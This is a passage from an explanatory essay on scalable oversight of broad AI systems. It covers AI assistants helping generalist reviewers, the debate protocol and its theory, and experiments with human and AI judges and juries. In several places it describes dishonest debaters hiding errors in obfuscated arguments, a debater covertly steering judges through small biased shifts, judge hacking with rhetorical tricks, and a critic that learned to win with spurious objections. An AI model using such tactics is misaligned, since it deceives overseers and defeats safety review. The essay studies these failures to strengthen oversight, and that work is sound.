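which brought it to 89.3%. They picked the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which flatters the figure a little, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

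They also tried nine ways of letting the AI help the workers with the harder sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy, which was showing workers the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Workers did better with or without the reasoning and verdict when the AI was right, but seeing them made workers do worse when it was wrong, while the evidence alone did not. A new round of workers given only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

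In a later round, the workers had more practice, and individuals were right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full answer with its confidence lowered it. Combining the AI with unassisted workers still gave 90.3% accuracy. Practice may also explain some of the earlier rise to 91.3%, because people from previous rounds could take part again.

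This suggests that a generalist should ask the assistant for the test report on the coating and the line of code that uses the sensor's constants, instead of asking whether the plan is safe. But checking one sentence is much easier than checking how the parts of a plan interact. This study and the one by Bowman and colleagues show that an assistant can supply knowledge a person lacks, but that is only part of what a generalist needs, and neither study asked people to find a cross-field error.

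The gains also look less dependable on a wider range of tasks. Shi and colleagues tried various ways of choosing between human and AI answers on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception and unsafe plans. The AI was right 65.3% of the time and groups of three people 62.5%, but they made different mistakes, so choosing perfectly between them would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below just using the better source, because the rules couldn't reliably identify when people were right and the AI was wrong.

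### A helper as broad as the system

A deeper problem with giving the generalist an assistant is that it may have the same blind spots as the system that wrote the plan. An assistant that knew only about coatings couldn't point out that the software depends on them. To notice connections across all the fields in the plan, the assistant has to be another system about as broad as the first, and it has probably learned from much of the same text.

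Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.60 between Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, and 0.41 between a model and a group of people. If two models are each right 65% of the time, a correlation of 0.60 means that the second is right on only about 26% of the questions the first gets wrong. Groups of people working without help were right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, although they were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall.

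When people had Sonnet's help, that figure fell to 21%, a drop similar to the one with subtasks. In this version Sonnet gave them up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right but were much less able to correct it on the rest. Specialists might be misled less often than these online workers were, but a panel would face the same problem if its assistant were the same model that wrote the plan, and the generalist would feel better informed while catching fewer of the errors that matter.

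Using a model from another company helps, but Hossain and colleagues found that even leading models from three companies made many of the same mistakes. Keeping the people independent for as long as possible probably helps more. The specialists could write their lists of assumptions before anyone consults the assistant, and the generalist could then use the assistant to add to the lists but never to remove anything. Someone else could then still find an interaction that the assistant missed.

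A panel could also measure the problem with the kind of red-team exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose. It would use flaws that arise only between two fields and count how many the generalist finds with and without the assistant. The more important test is on flaws that the overseen system produced by itself, because a similar assistant is most likely to miss those. The panel would have to find them by some other means, such as long trials or failures in use. Another option is to train the second system to argue against the first by rewarding it for exposing flaws in the plan.

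## Can debate reduce a broad question to one that a single expert can judge?

Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. A system rewarded for exposing flaws might notice an interaction that no specialist on a panel would think to look for. The two systems might also agree on most of a plan, leaving the panel only one disputed point to judge.

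In the basic protocol, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and only that debater wins. The debaters can be copies of the same model, which learns from its wins and losses much as chess programs have learned by playing themselves. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

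Debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say that whether it is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### From three fields to one question

Suppose a factory wants to discharge treated wastewater into a river, and an AI system called Alice argues that this is allowed. Alice makes three claims, which draw on chemistry, law and statistics respectively. First, the laboratory's test accurately measures the solvent in the water. Second, the permit allows the discharge if the factory can show with 95% confidence that the solvent averages less than 10 micrograms per litre. Third, sixteen samples averaged 8.5 micrograms per litre, and Alice calculates that this is enough to show that the true average is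 below 9.3.

A second system, Bob, argues that the factory is not allowed to discharge the water. Bob accepts the chemistry and the reading of the permit, and disputes only the figure of 9.3, because it was calculated as if the 16 samples were independent. Alice replies that they are independent, since the factory drew each one separately, hours apart. Bob disputes this too, pointing out that the factory took all the samples on only four days. The averages for those days were 6, 8, 9 and 11 micrograms, and samples from the same day were nearly identical.

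Alice can't dispute these numbers, because they are in the laboratory's report. The only remaining question is whether such samples count as 16 independent measurements or as about four. A statistician can answer that in a few minutes without knowing any chemistry or law. The answer is about four, which raises the upper limit to about 11 micrograms, so the factory has not met the permit's condition.

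Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. The debater challenging an answer needs just one flaw to win, so they have no reason to argue about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. One game between two strong players is evidence about all of those continuations, and a novice can count the final score.

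This looks ideal for a panel. The debaters find the disputed point, and the panel can choose which member to ask based on its subject. The panel would also no longer need to catch every flaw. When specialists who are each 90% reliable check a plan with ten flaws, they miss at least one 65% of the time. If Bob can find a flaw and the panel rejects the plan on that basis, only one judgement matters, and the panel wrongly approves the plan 10% of the time. With a single question to answer, it can also ask three specialists. If they err independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time.

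The drawback is that a debater chooses which question the expert judges. Suppose a sound plan has 100 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of being one that a specialist would wrongly reject. The chance that the plan contains at least one such step is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. If Bob can predict which step that is, he can defeat the plan by disputing it. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem, that people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges or giving better judges more weight. Neither would help much if most specialists in a field make the same mistake.

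### What a simple judge can decide

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI system gives it a solution, it can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a Sudoku. With two opposing systems and enough rounds, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

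If $H$ is the judge, $q$ the question and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the debaters' statements, Alice can be sure of winning when

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1.$$

Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge rules for her whatever Bob says.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is too high, her count for at least one half is too high, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides it in the same way. After about ten rounds, they reach a single number that Alice wrongly counted as prime, and the judge only has to check that number. For primes up to a trillion, the debate would need about 40 rounds.

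In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how many bits (zeros and ones) of the input and the debaters' statements the judge has to read. For an input of $n$ bits, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ to decide any problem that debate can efficiently decide.

Their method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob gives the location of a step that is wrong. The judge reads the location, then looks up the result of that step and the two values it was calculated from. If the computation has $s$ simple logical steps, the judge reads at most

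$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Nearly all of them are just the address of the disputed step. The judge makes one small judgement, however long the computation is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that little improvement is possible, since any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input requires reading at least about $\log_2 n$ bits.

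These results offer a panel limited reassurance. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range is wrong, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. PSPACE also concerns how hard problems are to compute, whereas a broad system's advantage over any one judge is mostly its knowledge.

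### Human judgement as an oracle

Much of what a panel has to decide, such as whether a medical study has serious flaws or whether an alert's threshold is reasonable, can't be written as a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with this by treating human judgement as an oracle, which answers any question put to it without revealing how it reached the answer.

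The article *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates the idea with a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI system searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws and analyses the rest. Each time the work requires human judgement, the system predicts what an expert would say. A second system then challenges one step, such as the inclusion of a study it considers flawed, and a human judges only that step. Humans answer the same number of questions however many studies there are. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than the review does. This fixes a weakness of the 2018 theory, in which an honest debater might have needed an astronomical number of steps.

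The oracle is also the reason the theory uses two debaters. A theorem shows that a single untrusted system can convince a simple judge of any true claim in PSPACE, but its proof needs access to the computation's inner workings, so it fails when part of the computation is a human opinion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that the corresponding theorem for debate still holds with an oracle.

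In this theory the oracle is right by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, contrast this with their own model, in which a claim is true or false regardless of what the human thinks, and the human may make mistakes when carrying out a check. The difference matters for a panel because if every cardiologist believes something false about heart failure, a debate that works perfectly will reach the false conclusion, and under the oracle model that counts as success.

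### An oracle made of specialists

None of these models has an oracle made up of people from different fields, so what follows about panels is an inference from the theory, not a proved result.

Disagreement within a field is the easiest complication to handle, because Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow the oracle's answers to vary. Alice gives the probability that a human would say yes. If Bob challenges it, the judge puts the question to the oracle many times and compares the results with Alice's figure. A panel would need many specialists to do this. If 60% of cardiologists would approve a threshold, it takes about 90 of them to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. In the model, every answer is also independent, even when the same question is repeated, but the answers of cardiologists who learned from the same textbooks are not.

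Gaps in the panel's knowledge are harder to handle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the model so that an oracle can answer "I don't know", but assumes that the debaters can break any question the oracle can't answer into a larger number of steps that humans can judge. A panel with coverage may satisfy this assumption within each field, but coverage doesn't guarantee it for a question that joins two fields.

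Unlike a single oracle, a panel also has to decide whom to ask. It could ask either the statistician or the cardiologist whether a six-month trial is long enough, and they might give different answers. A debater who expected the cardiologist to object would phrase it as a question about statistics. The panel could instead require approval from every expert whose field is relevant, but this would produce more false alarms.

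### Errors that nobody can find

The most serious known problem with debate is that an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), where human debaters argued about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither side can find the one that fails.

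Their simplest example uses a number that is the product of two enormous secret primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater can quickly prove that the number has factors, so at least one of the two claims is false. But finding out which one requires narrowing down where the factors are, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this large. The dishonest debater can keep splitting every range in two. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and at most two of them are false.

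To the judge, this looks much like an honest debate about a long argument. One debater says the argument is sound, the other says it must contain an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is right. In this example the honest debater might persuade the judge that searching for factors is a suspicious way to argue, but Barnes and Christiano found no such sign in the physics arguments.

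They also give a general strategy for the dishonest debater, who chooses a supporting claim that is about 50% likely to be true, argues for it, and argues that it implies the conclusion. Repeating this for each new claim spreads the probability of error across many claims. In a version that uses formal logic, ten levels produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checks ten at random finds it about 1% of the time.

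A broad system could spread such an argument over forty fields. Each specialist would find almost all the steps in their field correct, and Bob could not tell the panel which specialist to ask.

One possible defence is to test whether Alice could know what it claims to know. Bob multiplies two primes, keeps them secret, and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor of the product. If the copy can't answer, there is little reason to trust Alice's claims about the original number. The test requires Bob to create problems that look just like the disputed one but whose answers Bob knows. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example where creating such problems is computationally infeasible.

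### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another answer, prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true, so it doesn't need to identify which part is false. The protocol works if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities can't change the conclusion.

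Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain stability with an example. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would find it by picking at random only 2% of the time.

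Li and colleagues turn this into a new protocol, in which Bob may either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, which loses the debate for Alice if true, or choose a part at random for further debate. They measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice's original claim is false and the argument has $d$ levels, one run of the debate exposes an error with probability at least

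$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, one run has a one in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs are enough to catch it 95% of the time. If each claim has 99 parts, checking every part would mean checking nearly a million.

The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. Its guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier protocol's holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better.

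The plans that a safety panel has to approve are often sensitive to a single error. The implant is safe only if the cardiology, the coating, the statistics and the software are all sound. A claim like this, which is true only if all its parts are true, has a $\rho$ equal to the number of parts. If each claim splits into forty parts at each of three levels, one run of the debate has only a 1 in 64,000 chance of exposing a single hidden error, so debate saves nothing compared with checking every part.

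Redundancy can help, but only if it is in the argument itself. Chen and colleagues, whose proposed method uses only one AI system, also need a conclusion that survives a small share of wrong answers. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which protects against occasional human mistakes but doesn't make a lie easier to find. If forty parts must all be sound and five people judge each one, changing three of the 200 answers (1.5%) is enough to reverse the conclusion, provided all three are about the same part. With one person per part, it takes one answer in forty (2.5%).

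A better remedy is to change the plan so that the implant has three different ways to detect rising pressure and needs only two of them to work. The design would then fail only if at least two were unsound, in which case checking one at random would find a problem at least two-thirds of the time. A panel could insist on this kind of backup partly because it makes the safety argument easier to check.

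### Honest debaters and imperfect learners

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence the panel in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater usually has several honest ways to win and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In a debate about the implant, Alice could support every correct claim with studies of one supplier's products. The panel would reach the right verdict but might also come to prefer that supplier without good reason.

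Holland and colleagues demonstrate the possibility in a mathematical model of debate. Alice reports a probability at each step and loses if Bob shows that a report is too far off. The rules allow small errors, so Alice can shift many reports slightly in a direction that depends on an unrelated hidden fact. No single shift is large enough to lose the debate, but the information the shifts reveal about that fact can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues add a check for errors that keep going in the same direction over several rounds, which gives the judge more work. They don't show that trained models behave this way. Such shifts are more of a concern for a standing panel than for a judge of a single case, because the panel's members will carry any impressions they form into the next debate.

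In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the PSPACE results. An honest debater may have a winning strategy that a model can't find through training. They also doubt that future AI systems will surpass people mainly by solving harder computational problems. They argue that the systems will more likely have learned things about the world that people haven't. The broad system is a milder case, since each thing it has learned is already known to some person, but its advantage also comes from learning.

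In one model of debate, the debaters don't know the judge's standards at the start and have to infer them from the verdicts. Cooperation can then work better than competition. In one artificial example, debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters can keep giving wrong answers half the time even though each plays optimally by a standard worst-case measure.

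The judge's errors can also do disproportionate damage. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels need not cause many more than $k$ extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems that take $d$ mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, and on which $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. If $d$ is 10, each wrong verdict can cause on the order of ten mistakes. These are worst cases, not estimates of the effect on real models. But specialists often disagree about AI work, so a panel would certainly give some wrong verdicts. The debaters would also have to learn the standards of several professions at once.

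### A question that still belongs to two fields

Debate can help expose the flaw in the implant plan because Bob knows both materials science and software, and has a reason to look for a conflict between them. Debate is less certain to help if Bob is a copy of Alice. Chen and colleagues criticise debate for assuming that the debaters have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. Copies have equal abilities, but they also have the same blind spots, so neither will raise a flaw that both miss.

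Suppose Bob does notice. The materials scientist can confirm that the coating stiffens and therefore passes on less pressure, and the software engineer can confirm that the software's factory-set constants never change. Drawing a conclusion from their answers may then require neither specialty. Irving and colleagues give an example from abstract mathematics. If a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and there is only one forgetful functor, with only one left adjoint, then there is only one free functor. A judge can check that reasoning without knowing what any of the terms mean, though they expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

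Barnes and Christiano have debaters give conditional answers when the truth of one claim depends on another, and a panel can also handle some questions in a similar way. The materials scientist estimates that the sensor's response will fall by 8% in a year. The panel then asks the engineer whether the alert would still come on time if the response fell by 8%. The engineer can answer without knowing anything about coatings, because the 8% figure is all the engineer needs from the materials scientist.

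Debate works worst on a question that can't be separated in this way. Suppose tissue grows over the implant faster when the coating is stiffer, and the tissue also makes the coating stiffen faster. The cardiologist knows how tissue covers ordinary implants, and the materials scientist knows how the coating ages in a laboratory. Neither can give the other a figure to work with, because tissue growth and coating stiffness depend on each other. If nobody has studied the two processes together, the debate ends in a small, precise question that no panel member can answer.

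This case breaks the theory's assumptions. In Li and colleagues' model, every line of argument ends in a question that the oracle can answer, and people must be able to verify easily that the right answers to the parts give the right answer to the whole. To deal with arguments whose parts are true but misleading together, Barnes and Christiano let the debaters also dispute what the answers to the parts imply about the whole. For the tissue and the coating, that is the same two-field question, and there is still no single expert who can judge it.

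The best outcome may be for a debater to argue that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this argument, but only if the debater can defend it against an opponent who says the question has an answer. The manufacturer would then at least know which experiment to run, such as leaving coated sensors in living tissue for a year.

But Bob could make the same argument against a sound plan, because nobody will have tested most of the possible interactions between its fields. The panel would approve almost nothing if it rejected every plan with an untested interaction, but it could approve an implant that fails if it ignored such interactions. It would need people who know both fields to decide which untested interactions are likely enough to matter.

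## What have debate experiments found, with one judge and with a jury?

The theory of debate mostly assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, but researchers have also tested debate with real judges, both people and AI models. Debate has helped people judge questions they know little about, and it has helped some AI judges. But several experiments found no benefit, and debaters can learn to win by exploiting a judge's errors. Juries of lay people may do slightly better than single judges, but there is little evidence about juries of specialists.

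### A hidden text or a more skilled opponent

Much of the early work used QuALITY, the set of questions about stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer them. In later experiments, only the debaters could read the story, which was 5,000 to 8,000 words long, but they could show the judge certified quotations from it (Julian Michael, *Empirical Progress on Debate*). With this setup, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges, and that people were better judges than AI models. *On scalable oversight with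 weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that, without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, consider hidden information a poor substitute for a gap in ability, because a sufficiently sophisticated lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge. A judge who hasn't read a story lacks facts but would understand them at once, so one certified quotation can settle a question such as whether the gardener had a key. When the debaters are more skilled than the judge, the judge may have every document and still be unable to tell which argument is wrong.

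A panel facing a broad system is closer to the hidden-story case, because some member can follow each step within a field. The software engineer doesn't know that the implant's coating stiffens, but the materials scientist can confirm it, and the engineer could use that fact immediately. The comparison fails when the engineer would need to understand materials science to use the fact. It also fails when a single judge has to assess the whole plan, because most of the arguments are too technical for that judge.

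### One judge without expertise

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in five experiments with 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as exoplanets and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided they weren't viable.

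Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let Carro and colleagues measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, participants could question a single copy of Opus that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they became more confident.

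The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks, because that group started unusually low. Across all the experiments, people were right 48.5% of the time before they read anything, and a group that starts low by chance will tend to improve anyway. Another group, which read the same kind of debate before discussing it, went from 52.0% to 63.0%. The two groups together improved by about 13 percentage points, which seems a better estimate. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance with fewer than 100 people in each group.

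Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something about the topic or had just picked the winner. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. However, they gave only 28% of the verdicts.

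### Juries of people

A jury is several judges deciding the same debate. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate and also calculated what groups would have decided by voting. In a weighted vote, the votes of more confident people count for more.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
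| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The discussion groups had two to four members and a neutral coordinator, who ended the session after three to ten minutes. Everyone had already read the debate, and discussing it added nothing. In the version with AI models, where each model argued for one of the two statements, the small rise after discussion wasn't significant.

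Weighted voting scored highest, but the comparison with single judges is misleading. Carro and colleagues didn't recruit separate juries to vote. They reanalysed the answers of people from the one-judge and discussion experiments, who were individually right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A majority vote of the same people therefore added about one point, and weighting added about three more. If three jurors are each right 61.3% of the time and err independently, the jury theorem gives

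$$0.613^3 + 3 \times 0.613^2 \times 0.387 \approx 0.67.$$

Both kinds of vote scored slightly less than this. The percentages imply that there were about 72 groups, so weighted voting beat majority voting by only two groups. The experiment shows that groups improve after reading a debate, but it is much weaker evidence that a jury judges debates better than one of its members.

The result may also not carry over to difficult work. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because they required unfamiliar knowledge rather than long reasoning, and that no experts had checked the statements. A judge who reads 600 words about supersonic flight has a much easier task than one deciding whether an implant plan is safe.

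### Juries of AI models

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 still debating. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some models on the AI juries were told to start with the true general belief and others with the false one. Juries of three were split two to one and juries of seven four to three, and each debate went to both juries with a correct majority and juries with an incorrect one. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Majority votes were right 56.3% of the time with seven judges and 53.8% with three. But the design makes it hard for larger juries to help. If every model had kept its assigned belief and answered accordingly,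 half of the juries would have been wrong whatever their size.

Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach agreement through discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from juries in which the majority was right at the start. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When agreement wasn't required, discussion slightly lowered the accuracy of juries of seven copies, though not significantly, and raised the accuracy of diverse juries of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The benefit wasn't clear in diverse juries of three.

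The models tended to give in to the majority. In juries of three copies, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. When the jury had to agree, the minority judge gave in 54% of the time. In juries of copies, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they had started with the correct belief than when they had started with the false one. Diverse juries showed the opposite pattern, most clearly with seven members. Members of the diverse juries differed in both their underlying models and the demographic backgrounds they had to imitate, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in diverse juries.

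Experiments on judges without debaters also found little benefit from adding similar judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models decided whether answers were correct, the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. When the judges debated each other, they never did better than their strongest member alone.

The members of a human panel aren't copies of one another, so these figures don't predict how specialists would behave. But they give some reason to collect everyone's verdict before discussion and to let members keep disagreeing afterwards.

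### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied why debate helped some AI judges and not others, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose solutions a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree or disagree, so it didn't have to oppose a solution it thought was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic.

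They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. If $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge approved, $FP$ the number of incorrect ones it approved, and $FN$ the number of correct ones it rejected, then the score for correct solutions is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The same calculation for incorrect solutions gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In one consultancy experiment, the judge approved every solution. Since 60.8% were correct, its accuracy was 60.8%. But it scored 0.76 on correct solutions and zero on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 was only 0.38.

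Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of the five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. It mostly helped by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions, which is the more important error in training because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

Two conditions distinguished the successful pairs. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models didn't benefit. When the judge in these models reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% of the time with a critic. Because Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, they treat the two conditions as a hypothesis.

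*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, added mathematics and found that debate helped on five of eight pairs, with gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points in plain accuracy. The results were less positive for the second condition. Even on a pair where debate helped, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges may largely have been rubber-stamping the critic.

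A commenter on the update objected that this isn't really debate, since neither side has to win, and that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version isn't adversarial. Rebuttals also added almost nothing. On the pairs that benefited, a single statement from the critic led to the same verdict as the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. This means the method takes little compute, but also that the experiment provides little evidence about whether an honest critic could win a long argument against a dishonest opponent.

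The first condition may limit how much debate helps a panel. Within any one field, a broad system is no better than the best specialist, so a critic copied from it may have no advantage over an equally skilled panel member. By this account, debate would do little for a cardiologist who has time to check the cardiology carefully. It would help more when the cardiologist is short of time, or when the problem lies between cardiology and another field, where the critic knows more than any single member.

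The second condition is easier for a panel to control, because members can reach their own verdict before reading the critic's objection and then check the evidence it cites. A panel that considers only whether the critic sounds convincing is likely to repeat the critic's mistakes.

### Debaters who can change their minds

Jiang and colleagues replaced the contest with a method called disagreement resolution, in which two models that gave different answers look for the particular claim or inference they dispute. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. If they still disagree at the end, a weaker judge chooses between their answers.

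On three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The comparison used cases in which one model had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, so judges using standard debate did about as well as if they had picked between the two at random.

The judge may not have much to do with the improvement. If the models agree on the right answer with probability $P_T$ and still disagree at the end with probability $P_D$, and the judge settles a remaining disagreement correctly with probability $q$, then accuracy is roughly

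$$P_T + q\,P_D.$$

Suppose the models agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time, and still disagree the other 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is 65% if the judge guesses when they disagree, and only 74% if the judge is right in 80% of those cases. Being better at settling disagreements doesn't help when both models agree on a wrong answer, because the formula assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer they agree on.

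This method is good for getting answers from honest models, but it is a poor test of whether they are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both their method and debate are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. A panel could still use the method to find the crux, then have the relevant specialist check it even when the two models have reached agreement.

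### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily this works on people. They generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty, and those who answered correctly received a small bonus.

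The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but there wasn't enough data to establish any single trick's effect or to show that one worked better than another.

Only 30% of people could say which side had used a trick, and 11% could name the trick. Those who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that recognising a trick protects people somewhat, but people who already doubted an argument may also have been more likely to notice something wrong with it.

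Judges were also right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier.

The 8.6-point effect was measured on tricks that had already shown some promise. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. But the debaters used one trick at a time and knew nothing about the reader, whereas a model trained against a particular panel could learn which arguments worked on each member.

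*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success at improving judges' accuracy by training models to debate. In *Research update* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

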